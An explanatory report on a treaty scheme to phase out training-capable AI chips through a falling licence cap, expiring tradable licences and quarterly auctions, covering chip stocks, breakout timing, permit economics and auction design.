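# Phasing out training-capable AI chips with a falling cap, expiring licences and auctions

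## Why chips that serve AI models are also a training risk

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors designed for the large matrix calculations needed to train and run modern AI models. Training creates or changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's reply or a piece of code. Most accelerators now in data centres can do both, so they are training-capable even if their owners currently use them only for inference.

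Proposals for international agreements on AI often focus on training, because training produces more capable models. Such an agreement has to settle what happens to the millions of chips already in use. People depend on these chips for inference, but their owners could also use them for training.

### One chip for both jobs

A language model runs as a long series of matrix multiplications with simpler steps in between. During training, thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) pass through the model at once. The software compares the model's predictions with the real text, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights. Then it repeats the cycle on new text.

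During inference, the chip first processes the user's whole prompt in one pass. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* explains that this phase consists of the same kind of arithmetic as training, one large matrix multiplied by another. The model then produces its reply one token at a time, and each token requires reading all the model's weights from memory. Memory speed therefore limits how fast the model can reply, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Operators use some of that idle capacity by processing many users' requests together, which turns the work into large matrix multiplications again.

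A good inference chip therefore needs fast arithmetic for prompts and fast memory for replies. It also needs fast links to other chips, because large models do not fit on one. Training needs all three and depends most on the links. The chips calculate in parallel within each training step, but Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) points out that every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can start. The largest models are trained on tens of thousands of chips working as one machine. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the most common accelerators, have all three features, and programmers can use them for any task that splits into parallel calculations.

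Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, shows how easily the use of chips can change. Its GPUs originally trained models. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took over the site's entire capacity, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, to serve its customers. No limit on training would forbid that switch to inference, but nothing in the hardware prevents the reverse. Chips that a company bought only for serving and spread over many small sites, with slow connections between them, would make a poorer training cluster. A few newer designs also suit inference much better than training, though whether engineers can make a chip that serves large models but is useless for training is a harder question.

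### The size of a training run

Engineers state the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Four quantities multiply to give it:

C = N × s × u × t

Here C is the size of the run in FLOP, N the number of chips, s each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, u the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice, and t the running time in seconds. The share u is below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips.

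AI chips are usually compared with the H100, an Nvidia GPU. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives the H100's "total processing performance" as about 15,800. That rating is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so an H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. If 100,000 H100s ran for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of peak, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The 40% and the 90 days are illustrative assumptions.

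For comparison, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. As of mid-2026, the largest training run recorded by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions above, a run of that size occupies about 160,000 H100s for three months, or half as many for six months. Limiting the number of chips therefore slows a large run but does not by itself limit its size.

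### How many chips there are

Chips differ widely in computing power, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents instead of simply counting them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this figure by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

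The H100-equivalent ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, so it is a reasonable unit for a treaty about training. It is a worse measure of how much service the public gets from the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent therefore provided nearly 1.8 times as much of this capacity as the year before. A cap in H100-equivalents would restrict users less than expected from the number alone, as long as better chips kept replacing older ones under it.

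Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes a quarter or two, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running then. Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) gives a world total of 20.2 million for 31 March 2026. This total may count only chips in operation, since it is almost exactly the number sold by three months earlier.

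The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that it has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The pace has slowed somewhat. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. But the additions are still large. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips alone. If the total stock grew 2.6-fold over 2026, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but a treaty negotiated on the figures for early 2026 would already be badly out of date.

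### Who owns them and what they do

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The ownership data exclude chips smuggled into China, but a licensing body would still find that a few very large companies, most of them under one government, own most of the stock.

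The companies that train the most capable models are mostly not the owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers had at their disposal in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
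| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6 million, probably less than half of what was running at the time. The rest went to smaller developers, firms that run freely downloadable models, and the systems that choose ads and posts for Google's and Meta's users, among other uses. A rule that applied only to the leading developers would not cover most of the world's training-capable chips.

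The split of the stock between inference and research is less certain. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving users and research and development, after giving research a larger share in 2024. According to press reports that Epoch AI compiled, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing power for research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. "Research" here covers far more than the final training of a model, and most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments. There is no comparable estimate for the whole world, and Epoch AI is unsure even how the big cloud companies divide their chips between rental, their own AI laboratories and their other products.

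Better numbers would require AI companies to disclose how they use their chips. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish audited totals. They illustrate the format with invented figures, in which a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers.

### How long they last

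If a treaty only stopped the production of training-capable chips, the existing ones would take a long time to wear out. According to a note by the investment research firm Alpine Macro, cited in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025), Google still runs chips seven to eight years old at full capacity, and software improvements have made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as at launch. The investor Michael Burry is much more pessimistic about old chips. He accuses technology companies of writing off their hardware too slowly, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

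One analysts' note is weak evidence of how long chips last. But Burry's complaint is about how long a chip earns enough to justify its price. A treaty has to consider how long chips work, because a government that wants to train a forbidden model may not care whether they pay for themselves. Most of the stock is also new. It tripled during 2025, so about two thirds of the capacity sold by the end of that year was less than a year old. If those chips last as long as Google's have, they will still be running in 2032.

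### What a limit on training leaves behind

Computing power is a good target for regulation because large training runs need conspicuous buildings and a great deal of electricity, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and FLOP can be counted (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). But a threshold such as the EU's applies to training runs rather than to chips, and Ansari notes that the existing rules depend on developers to report their own figures truthfully. Owners keep their chips and can switch them from answering questions to training a successor model by loading different software.

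The margin for error is small because one training run needs only a small share of the chip stock. The 160,000 H100s in the illustration above are less than 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in early 2026. If a treaty removed nine tenths of that stock, the remaining 2 million could still do a dozen runs of Grok 4's size at once. A single site might be enough for a run, since the largest data centre held about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and about 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and several sites due by 2028 would exceed 2 million each. Chips that a treaty permits for inference would therefore leave room for a breakout, which is a sudden switch to forbidden training by a state or a company. The same four-factor formula gives the number of days a breakout would take.

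Removing the chips would also disrupt OpenAI's products, which about a billion people use, as well as search engines, advertising and a growing share of software work. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so the owners would have strong financial reasons to resist.

One answer is a falling cap, under which an international authority licenses a limited amount of training-capable capacity for inference. The licences expire, and the authority auctions fewer of them each round, usually down to zero, while chips that can only run finished models take over the work. A second answer is immediate removal, in which states ban training-capable chips at once and owners give them up for destruction or sealed storage. A third is control of use, in which owners keep their chips and go on serving customers while inspectors and technical safeguards monitor for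 forbidden training.

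## The case for a falling cap on licensed chips, and how it would work

The falling cap is a compromise between removing training-capable chips immediately and controlling how they are used. Owners keep some of these chips for a few years, but fewer as the cap falls, so the danger of a breakout shrinks in steps. This also gives manufacturers time to build inference-only chips that can take over the work.

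No publication appears to set out the whole scheme. Its parts exist separately, in proposals that cap something else or serve another purpose, and in half a century of economic research on pollution permits.

### Permit schemes for AI computing

Most of these proposals are versions of cap-and-trade, in which a government fixes a total, gives out or sells permits that add up to it, and lets the holders trade them. The proposal most like a chip phase-out concerns phones and laptops. It is part of Plan A, the recommendations in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to stop racing towards superintelligence. Plan A mainly regulates AI chips in data centres, but the AI Futures Project also considered whether someone could train a large model on consumer devices. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not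 A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, the project estimates that this would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could enlist in secret.

If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice today's level, the options under the plan would be cap-and-trade for ordinary consumer chips, a redesign that makes the chips unusable for AI training, or both. With both, ordinary chips would fall under the cap and redesigned chips would be unlimited. At current growth rates, the question would arise in the mid-2030s.

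A phase-out of data-centre chips would need the same two-class rule, because without it manufacturers could escape the cap by changing the chip. The two schemes differ considerably in other ways. The consumer version limits new devices and doesn't require anyone to renew a permit or give up a device. Astral Codex Ten expects buyers to notice it only as a temporary tax.

Plan A also contains a permit scheme for industry. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, quotes a passage in which the participating countries let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. By 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The American computing cap is about 100 times the extrapolated world stock at the end of 2026. The scheme is meant to slow explosive growth and does not take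 any chips out of service.

Other proposals would cap the use of chips. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes capping the computing power that goes into high-stakes training runs in a given period. Developers would need permits for each run, and independent evaluators would set a multiplier according to the developer's safeguards. A developer with a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 80% of the computing power it used, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 150%. The aim is to give developers a financial reason to work on safety. Christoph concedes that regulators would struggle to define a high-stakes run and that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. Licensing the chips themselves avoids both problems, because a chip needs a licence whatever it is used for.

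Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would cap inference and leave training free, which is the reverse of what a training treaty needs. They want to cut emissions and help academics and small companies compete, and they consider a cap on all AI computing "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". Each company would receive a free yearly allowance of electric power for inference:

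A = O × B × C

Here A is the allowance, O the company's output in FLOP, B a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C an adjustment factor that is normally 1. An efficient company uses less power per FLOP than the benchmark and sells the rest of its allowance.

The formula does not fix the total number of allowances. If output grows 20% a year, the benchmark has to fall about 17% a year to keep that total constant. Power is also the wrong unit for a treaty on training, because a chip that performs more operations per watt would need fewer allowances but be more useful for a breakout.

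None of these schemes shrinks the stock of chips. Larsen (2026), who co-wrote *Plan A*, lists research still to do. The list includes international limits on countries' stocks or purchases of GPUs among the strategies that nobody has yet worked through as a detailed scenario. It also discusses an objection by the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares the computing power that Plan A allows to accumulate to dry tinder, because its owners could quickly redirect it to prohibited research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen suggests a variant that limits computing power itself, and thinks it would be easier to enforce.

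Larsen also estimates how much a smaller chip stock would slow AI development after a collapse. With a tenth of the computing power for research, the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors would run about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, cutting the stock by four fifths would slow it by a factor of about 3.5. The estimate depends on how fast AI software is improving, which Larsen calls the main source of uncertainty, but it suggests that even a half-finished phase-out would slow this period.

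### What one licence covers

Each licence would let its holder run one H100-equivalent of training-capable capacity for inference until a fixed date. A Google TPUv7, at 2.3 H100-equivalents, would need 2.3 licences. If the authority counted chips instead, owners would swap less powerful chips for more powerful ones, and the permitted computing power would rise without any change in the cap.

Each licence would have four entries: the chip, the site, the permitted use and the term.

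The chip entry would contain a serial number and, where the hardware allows it, a cryptographic identity that inspectors can check remotely. Inspectors would use the site entry to find the chip. The authority would also use it to track how much capacity is accumulating in one place, because concentrated capacity is the most useful for training.

At its simplest, a licence would list the permitted use as "inference", and the authority would rely on inspectors to notice anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, describes a far stricter version. An international authority certifies particular operations, such as running Meta's Llama 70B model on one type of Nvidia server, and issues the only code the chips can run. The authority would then have to approve every new model and every improvement to the serving software before customers could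 benefit.

A less intrusive licence term would limit how many chips the operator may link tightly together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that efficient inference needs dozens to a few hundred closely connected chips, while large-scale training links thousands. Training also sends far more data between groups of chips, because it passes intermediate results where inference passes little more than tokens. A licence could therefore allow fast links within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow links between groups.

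A licence could expire on a set date or after a set amount of computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as cryptographic keys that unlock a set number of operations. Once the chip has performed them, it shuts down or slows until the operator obtains a new key. This would enforce expiry without an inspector, but only on chips built to require a key.

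A quota of operations would do little to prevent training, however. An H100 running at its peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second for two years performs about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If 160,000 licensed H100s were used for a training run the size of Grok 4's, each would use only about 5% of that quota. To prevent training, the authority would still depend on the permitted-use entry and the falling number of licences.

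### Trading and expiry

Holders could sell the unexpired part of a licence. Suppose a company replaces 50,000 of its GPUs with inference-only chips nine months before their licences end. It could sell those nine months to a competitor that is behind on its own replacements. The authority would approve the transfer and record the new chip and its site, and the total number of licensed chips would stay the same. A holder could also move a licence to another existing chip if the original failed.

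Unused licences should lapse, so that holders cannot save them for later years. Carbon markets usually let companies save leftover allowances, and Bornstein and Bedi would too. This does little harm with carbon dioxide, because a tonne warms the climate by about the same amount whichever year it is emitted, but the danger from training-capable chips depends on how many are running at one time. If operators left a million licences idle in each of three years and used them all in the fourth, 3 million units more than the cap would be running just when the treaty was supposed to have brought the stock close to zero.

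When a licence expires, the owner has to buy another one for the chip or take the chip out of service. Retired chips would go to the authority for destruction or sealed storage, since an unlicensed chip is a breakout risk if left in its rack and a greater risk if sold on the open market. The owner might be tempted to declare the chip broken and sell it secretly, but a deposit would reduce the temptation. Bornstein and Bedi cite Michigan's bottle-deposit law, under which people returned 95% of bottles after one year, and they suggest deposits that AI companies would get back for efficient or safe models. Chip owners would likewise pay a deposit on each chip when they first register it and get the money back when they hand it in.

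### A five-year schedule

In an illustrative example with round numbers, the cap starts at 10 million units, where one unit is one H100-equivalent, and falls by 2 million a year. Demand for inference also starts at 10 million units and grows 20% a year. One unit of inference-only capacity is the amount that serves as many users as one licensed unit.

| End of year | Cap (million units) | Demand (million units) | Inference-only capacity needed (million units) | Licences sold each quarter of that year (million) |
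|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 8 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 20.7 | 18.7 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 0 |

Inference-only capacity has to cover both the growth in demand and the fall in the cap. Manufacturers must add 4 million units in the first year and about 6 million in the fifth. The chip industry already produces on that scale. The difficulty would be having a suitable inference-only design ready and in production in the first year.

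The assumption about demand favours the scheme. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year. If demand for inference grew that fast, inference-only capacity would have to reach 18 million units after one year and about 62 million after two. Better software and more efficient models would meet part of the demand without new chips, but probably not most of it. Where capacity fell short, operators would raise prices or ration their services.

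The size of the first cap matters too. Christoph recalls that the European Union's carbon market, launched in 2005, issued too many permits at first and prices crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have now fallen by roughly 47%. A chip authority could easily make the same mistake, because estimates of the number of chips are rough. If it set the first cap at 20 million chips when only 14 million were running, and then cut 2 million a year, no owner would have to retire a chip for three years. The authority would therefore have to count the chips before it first sold licences.

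How long chips last also affects the schedule. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, puts the life of an AI chip at "typically only a few years", though Google's oldest chips have reportedly lasted much longer. Suppose production of training-capable chips has stopped and the existing ones are evenly spread in age. With a four-year life, 2.5 million of the 10 million wear out each year, which is faster than the cap falls, so licences would be nearly worthless. With an eight-year life, only 1.25 million wear out each year, and the cap forces out another 750,000 in the first year. The actual stock is young, so few chips would wear out early in the schedule, and the cap would have to force out most of the chips removed in those years.

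The authority would stagger the licences so that they don't all expire on the same day. On the first day it would issue 10 million licences in eight groups of 1.25 million. One group would expire after three months, another after six, and so on up to two years. Each quarter for the first two years, 1.25 million licences would expire and the cap would fall by 0.5 million, so the authority would sell 0.75 million new two-year licences. From the third year, only 0.75 million would expire each quarter, so the authority could sell 0.25 million.

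This matches the cap exactly until the end of year four, when eight groups of 0.25 million remain. In year five, the cap should fall by 0.5 million each quarter, but only 0.25 million licences expire. Even if the authority sells nothing, 1 million units are still licensed at the end of year five, and the last licences expire a year late.

The licences must therefore get shorter near the end. If those sold in year four run for one year instead of two, 0.5 million expire in each quarter of year five and the stock reaches zero on time. Simply barring licences from outlasting year five would leave the stock above the cap for most of that year and then force 1.25 million units out of service on the last day.

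Governments could back away from the schedule before that. If inference-only chips were late, users and companies would press for a slower schedule. Companies that expected an extension would have less reason to order the new chips, and that would be part of why the chips were late. Short licences help because nobody holds a right that runs far beyond the published cap, but they cannot stop member states from agreeing to change the cap.

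### What a licence is worth

An operator deciding how much to bid has to compare the licensed chip with the best alternative. Suppose it has space and electricity for one more unit of capacity. It can keep an existing GPU there, with a licence, or buy an inference-only chip that needs none. The most it should pay for a year's licence is the difference in earnings:

v = (r − m) − (r′ − m′ − p)

The licensed chip brings in revenue r and costs m to run. The inference-only chip brings in r′, costs m′ to run, and has a purchase price of p a year when spread over its life. The licensed chip's purchase price does not appear because the owner has already paid it.

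Say the GPU brings in $12,000 a year and costs $2,000 to run, leaving $10,000. The inference-only chip brings in $11,000 and costs $2,000 to run and $4,000 a year to buy, leaving $5,000. A one-year licence for the GPU is then worth up to the difference, $5,000. A year later, a better inference-only chip brings in $12,000 and costs $1,500 to run and $3,000 a year to buy, leaving $7,500, so a licence for that year is worth up to $2,500. An operator that foresaw the improvement would bid at most $7,500 for a two-year licence, before interest.

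As the substitutes improve, licence prices fall even though there are fewer licences. Once an inference-only chip earns as much as an old GPU, even after subtracting the new chip's purchase price, owners lose nothing by retiring the GPU and have little reason to oppose the last cuts. If no inference-only chips are on sale, the licence is worth the GPU's whole $10,000, and more if a shortage pushes up the price of AI services. The authority could therefore use licence prices to check each quarter whether the replacement was on course.

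Price is an imperfect signal because a government planning a breakout would value a GPU's ability to train, which the formula leaves out, and could outbid every honest operator. An authority that sold to the highest bidder without further checks would send chips to the buyers it should trust least. Limits on how many licences one holder or country can hold are therefore part of the safety case for the scheme.

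### Which chips go first

The economic argument for trading comes from pollution control. John Dales, a Canadian economist, proposed in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968) that a public board should fix the total amount of waste that may enter a region's waters, sell that many rights and require every polluter to hold them. The board would not need to know each factory's cost of cutting waste. Factories that could cut cheaply would do so, and the others would buy rights. The United States later used tradable quotas in phasing out leaded petrol and ozone-depleting refrigerants.

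Suppose three operators have 100 GPUs each, and the cap requires them to retire 100 in total. One runs a popular chatbot that works almost as well on inference-only chips, and would lose $1,000 a year for each GPU it gave up. Another ranks advertisements and would lose $3,000 per GPU. The third runs unusual scientific models that nobody has adapted to those chips, and would lose $6,000. If each retires a third of its GPUs, they lose about $333,000 a year in total. If they can trade, the chatbot company retires all 100 of its GPUs and sells its licences to the other two, and the total loss falls to $100,000 a year.

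Trading therefore first removes GPUs from the uses that would lose least by switching to a substitute. The chatbot may matter far more to the public than the advertisements do, but its operator gives up its GPUs first because the chatbot's users would hardly notice the switch. Where no substitute exists, the order depends on who can pay, and an advertising company might outbid a hospital. A treaty could set some licences aside to prevent this.

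W. David Montgomery gave the argument a mathematical form in 1972. In *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs*, Montgomery proved that a competitive market in licences can reach a pollution target at the lowest total cost, whoever holds the licences at the start. Bornstein and Bedi's model contains a small version of this result. They assume that a company's loss from poor model performance is 1/x^k, where x is the amount of computing it uses and k a positive number. Each unit of computing costs a. Without permits, the company does best by using

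x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

When it also needs a permit for each unit, at a price b, the best amount becomes

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 units. If permits cost 0.03, it uses 5. The formula does not include the number of permits the company received for free. A company given 8 permits sells 3 and one given 2 buys 3, so both use 5 units. Free permits make a company richer without changing how much computing it uses, so a treaty could choose between giving licences away and auctioning them based on fairness and revenue.

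Bornstein and Bedi prove this for a single year and a fixed permit price. In a real market the price would move until total use matched the number of permits. Their allocation rule, unlike an auction, also weakens the result over several years, because a company that produces more this year receives a larger allowance later and so has a reason to keep using its chips.

Montgomery's proof assumes a competitive market, but a few very large companies own most of the chips. The auction rules would have to stop any of them from buying licences it did not need just to keep them from a competitor. Montgomery also allowed for the same tonne of pollution doing more harm in some places than in others, and the risk from a chip likewise depends on where it is. If a licence could move from an isolated site with 500 GPUs to a campus with 500,000, trade would make a breakout easier without breaching the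 cap. The authority could borrow Christoph's multiplier and require, for example, 1.5 licences per unit at very large sites.

### Why a cap and not a tax

An authority could also charge a yearly tax on each chip instead of capping the number. Owners would then retire every GPU whose advantage over an inference-only chip was worth less than the tax. This would be a Pigouvian tax, which makes companies pay for harm they cause to others. Bornstein and Bedi list electricity, emissions and FLOP as possible targets for a Pigouvian tax on AI. They object to an existing proposal to tax data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, partly because companies would move elsewhere to avoid it. Relocation would be less of a problem under a treaty with nearly universal membership.

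A tax makes the cost to owners predictable but leaves the number of chips uncertain, and a cap does the opposite. The two could produce the same result if the authority knew exactly what owners would lose by retiring their chips, but nobody can say years in advance how good the substitutes will be. Suppose the authority sets the tax at $2,000 a year per GPU, expecting new chips to bring the GPU's advantage below that for 2 million units. If the new chips are worse than expected and the advantage stays at $2,500, owners pay the tax and keep their GPUs. Under a cap, the 2 million units are still retired and the price of a licence rises to $2,500.

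Martin Weitzman worked out which mistake is worse in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Applied to chips, Weitzman's formula is

Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2 C″²)

Δ is the expected advantage of a tax over a cap, and σ² is the variance of the authority's error about the cost of retiring one more unit. C″ is the rate at which that cost rises as owners retire more. B″ is the rate at which the safety benefit of retiring one more unit changes, and it is negative if each unit adds less safety than the one before. If the benefit of retiring one more unit falls faster than the cost rises, B″ + C″ is negative and the cap is better.

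For example, suppose the cost of retiring one more unit rises by $1,000 for each million units retired, and the authority's typical error is $1,500. A tax would then typically miss its target by 1.5 million units. If the benefit of retiring one more unit falls by $3,000 per million, Δ is −$2.25 billion a year, which favours the cap. If it falls by only $200 per million, Δ is +$0.9 billion a year, which favours the tax.

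Whether Weitzman's formula favours a cap depends on how the benefit of retiring chips changes from one unit to the next, and the size of the risk from AI does not settle that. On the assumptions behind the earlier training illustration, 10 million H100-equivalents could repeat a run of Grok 4's size in about a day and a half, and 8 million in just under two days. The first 2 million retirements would therefore add about nine hours of warning. In those early years, it would matter little for safety whether owners retired 1.5 million units or 2.5 million, so the formula gives no strong reason to prefer a cap.

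Later, when the stock has fallen to 2 million units, the same run takes about a week, and with 200,000 units it takes about ten weeks. If other states need two months to detect a breakout and respond, the treaty has to bring the stock below roughly 240,000 units. Even slightly above that number, they would respond too late, but once the stock is below it, retiring another unit adds much less benefit. Weitzman's comparison favours fixing the quantity when the benefit drops this sharply.

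The better argument for a cap in the early years is that inspectors can check it by counting chips and comparing the total with the licences. A tax is harder to compare across countries, because a government could collect it from its companies and return the money through a subsidy or a tax break, and its chips would keep running. States giving up a strategic asset will want to know how many chips their rivals still have, which they could not learn from tax receipts.

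## How the licence auctions would be designed

Under the illustrative five-year schedule, the treaty authority would sell 750,000 identical two-year licences every quarter for the first two years. Most buyers would be large companies that want tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Buyers that large can influence the price they pay for every licence, so the auction rules have to deal with their market power.

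### Three auction formats

In a sealed-bid auction, each company privately submits the number of licences it wants and the price it offers. The authority ranks the bids from highest to lowest and accepts them until the licences run out. Under uniform pricing, all winners pay the same price, which here is the highest rejected bid. Under pay-as-bid rules, each winner pays its own bid.

In an ascending clock auction, the authority announces a low price per licence, and each company states how many licences it would buy at that price. If the total exceeds the supply, the authority raises the price and asks again. Companies may keep or reduce their quantities but not increase them. The auction ends when the total no longer exceeds the supply, and every winner pays the final price for each licence.

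Governments have long used the sealed formats to sell their debt. *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of 48 countries in which 24 used pay-as-bid auctions, 9 used uniform pricing and 9 used both. The US Treasury adopted uniform pricing for all its marketable securities in 1998, nearly four decades after the economist Milton Friedman recommended it.

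Under pay-as-bid rules, a company that would pay $4,000 for a licence bids less and tries to guess the lowest bid that will win. Uniform pricing makes this guessing unnecessary for a bidder who wants a single licence, because a winner's own bid doesn't set the price. A bidder who wants many licences still has a reason to guess, because one of its own bids can set the price.

### How a large bidder lowers the price

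Suppose four companies bid honestly for the 750,000 licences in a uniform-price auction:

| Bidder | Licences wanted | Bid per licence | Licences won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | $4,000 | 400,000 |
| B | 300,000 | $3,500 | 300,000 |
| C | 200,000 | $2,500 | 50,000 |
| D | 200,000 | $1,500 | 0 |

The authority rejects C's bid for its last 150,000 licences, so the price is $2,500 and the revenue is $1.875 billion. A values each licence at $1,500 more than it pays, so it gains $600 million in total.

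Now suppose A asks for only 250,000 licences. C gets all 200,000 it wants, the highest rejected bid is D's, and the price drops to $1,500. A has fewer licences but gains $2,500 on each, or $625 million in total. The authority's revenue falls to $1.125 billion. Economists call this tactic demand reduction. It also sends 150,000 licences to a company that values each one $1,500 less than A does, so the same number of chips produces $225 million less value.

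The tactic increases a bidder's gain only if the bidder is large and well informed. If B halved its request instead, the price would fall just as far, but B's gain would stay at $300 million. If C had secretly wanted 220,000 licences, the price would stay at $2,500 when A cut its request to 250,000, and A's gain would fall to $375 million.

A few cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and each knows roughly how many chips the others have. They would also get plenty of practice at bidding against each other, because the auction would be held every quarter.

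Ausubel and colleagues give a more extreme example with two bidders and two licences. Each bidder values both licences equally, at some amount between 0 and 100 that the other does not know. If each bids its true value for one licence and zero for the second, neither can do better by changing its bids. The highest rejected bid sets the price, and it is zero, so each bidder gets a licence for nothing. Ausubel and colleagues also prove that, when bidders value every unit equally up to a limit, uniform pricing almost never gets all the licences to the bidders who value them most.

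Competition helps limit demand reduction. In the experiments in *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014), adding bidders or units significantly weakened it. Ausubel and colleagues cite sports card auctions in which it shrank as competition grew but did not disappear.

### Clocks and collusion

In a clock auction, the four companies would ask for 1.1 million licences at $1,000. Just above $1,500, D would drop out and demand would fall to 900,000. If the authority published that total, A would know that it could end the auction at once by giving up 150,000 licences, and would no longer have to guess what C wanted.

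Bidders also have a legitimate reason to want the demand totals announced in each round of a clock auction. Nobody knows how good inference-only chips will be in two years, and the totals help bidders learn what others think a licence is worth. The authority could hide the totals, but bidders would then learn much less.

A German spectrum auction in 1999, described in Paul Klemperer's *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), showed how easily two large bidders can coordinate. The government offered ten blocks of spectrum, and each new bid on a block had to exceed the last by at least 10%. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks and 20 million on the other five. Since 18.18 million plus 10% is almost exactly 20 million, its rival T-Mobil understood this as an offer to split the blocks. T-Mobil bid 20 million on the cheaper five, and the auction ended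 after two rounds.

*Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw and colleagues, 2009) compared the three formats in laboratory experiments. The clock raised less money than either sealed format, whether or not the participants could talk to one another. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market of north-eastern US states, sells its permits in quarterly sealed-bid auctions with uniform pricing. The same design looks like the best starting point for chip licences. Bidders would see a new price every three months, which would give them much of the information a clock would provide.

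### Remedies and their costs

Switching to pay-as-bid would not remove A's market power. If the others bid honestly, A could bid $1,501 for 400,000 licences. B and C would take 500,000 and A would get the remaining 250,000, again gaining about $625 million. B and C would lower their own bids in response, and the outcome would depend on who best guessed the others' bids. Ausubel and colleagues find that neither format is better in general. In one of their examples, where one bidder is likely to value the licences more than the other, pay-as-bid raises 62 on average, while uniform pricing raises either 73 or nothing, depending on how the bidders behave.

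In an auction designed by the economist William Vickrey, companies do best by bidding what the licences are worth to them. Each winner pays the value of the rival bids it displaces. A's 400,000 licences displace C's bid for 150,000 and D's for 200,000, and nobody else bid for the last 50,000. A therefore pays $675 million, or about $1,690 per licence. Asking for fewer licences than it wants would not reduce the charge for those it still wins, because that charge depends only on other companies' bids. But B pays $2,000 per licence, and an international authority would find it hard to explain why the largest company gets a discount. The auction would also raise only $1.35 billion.

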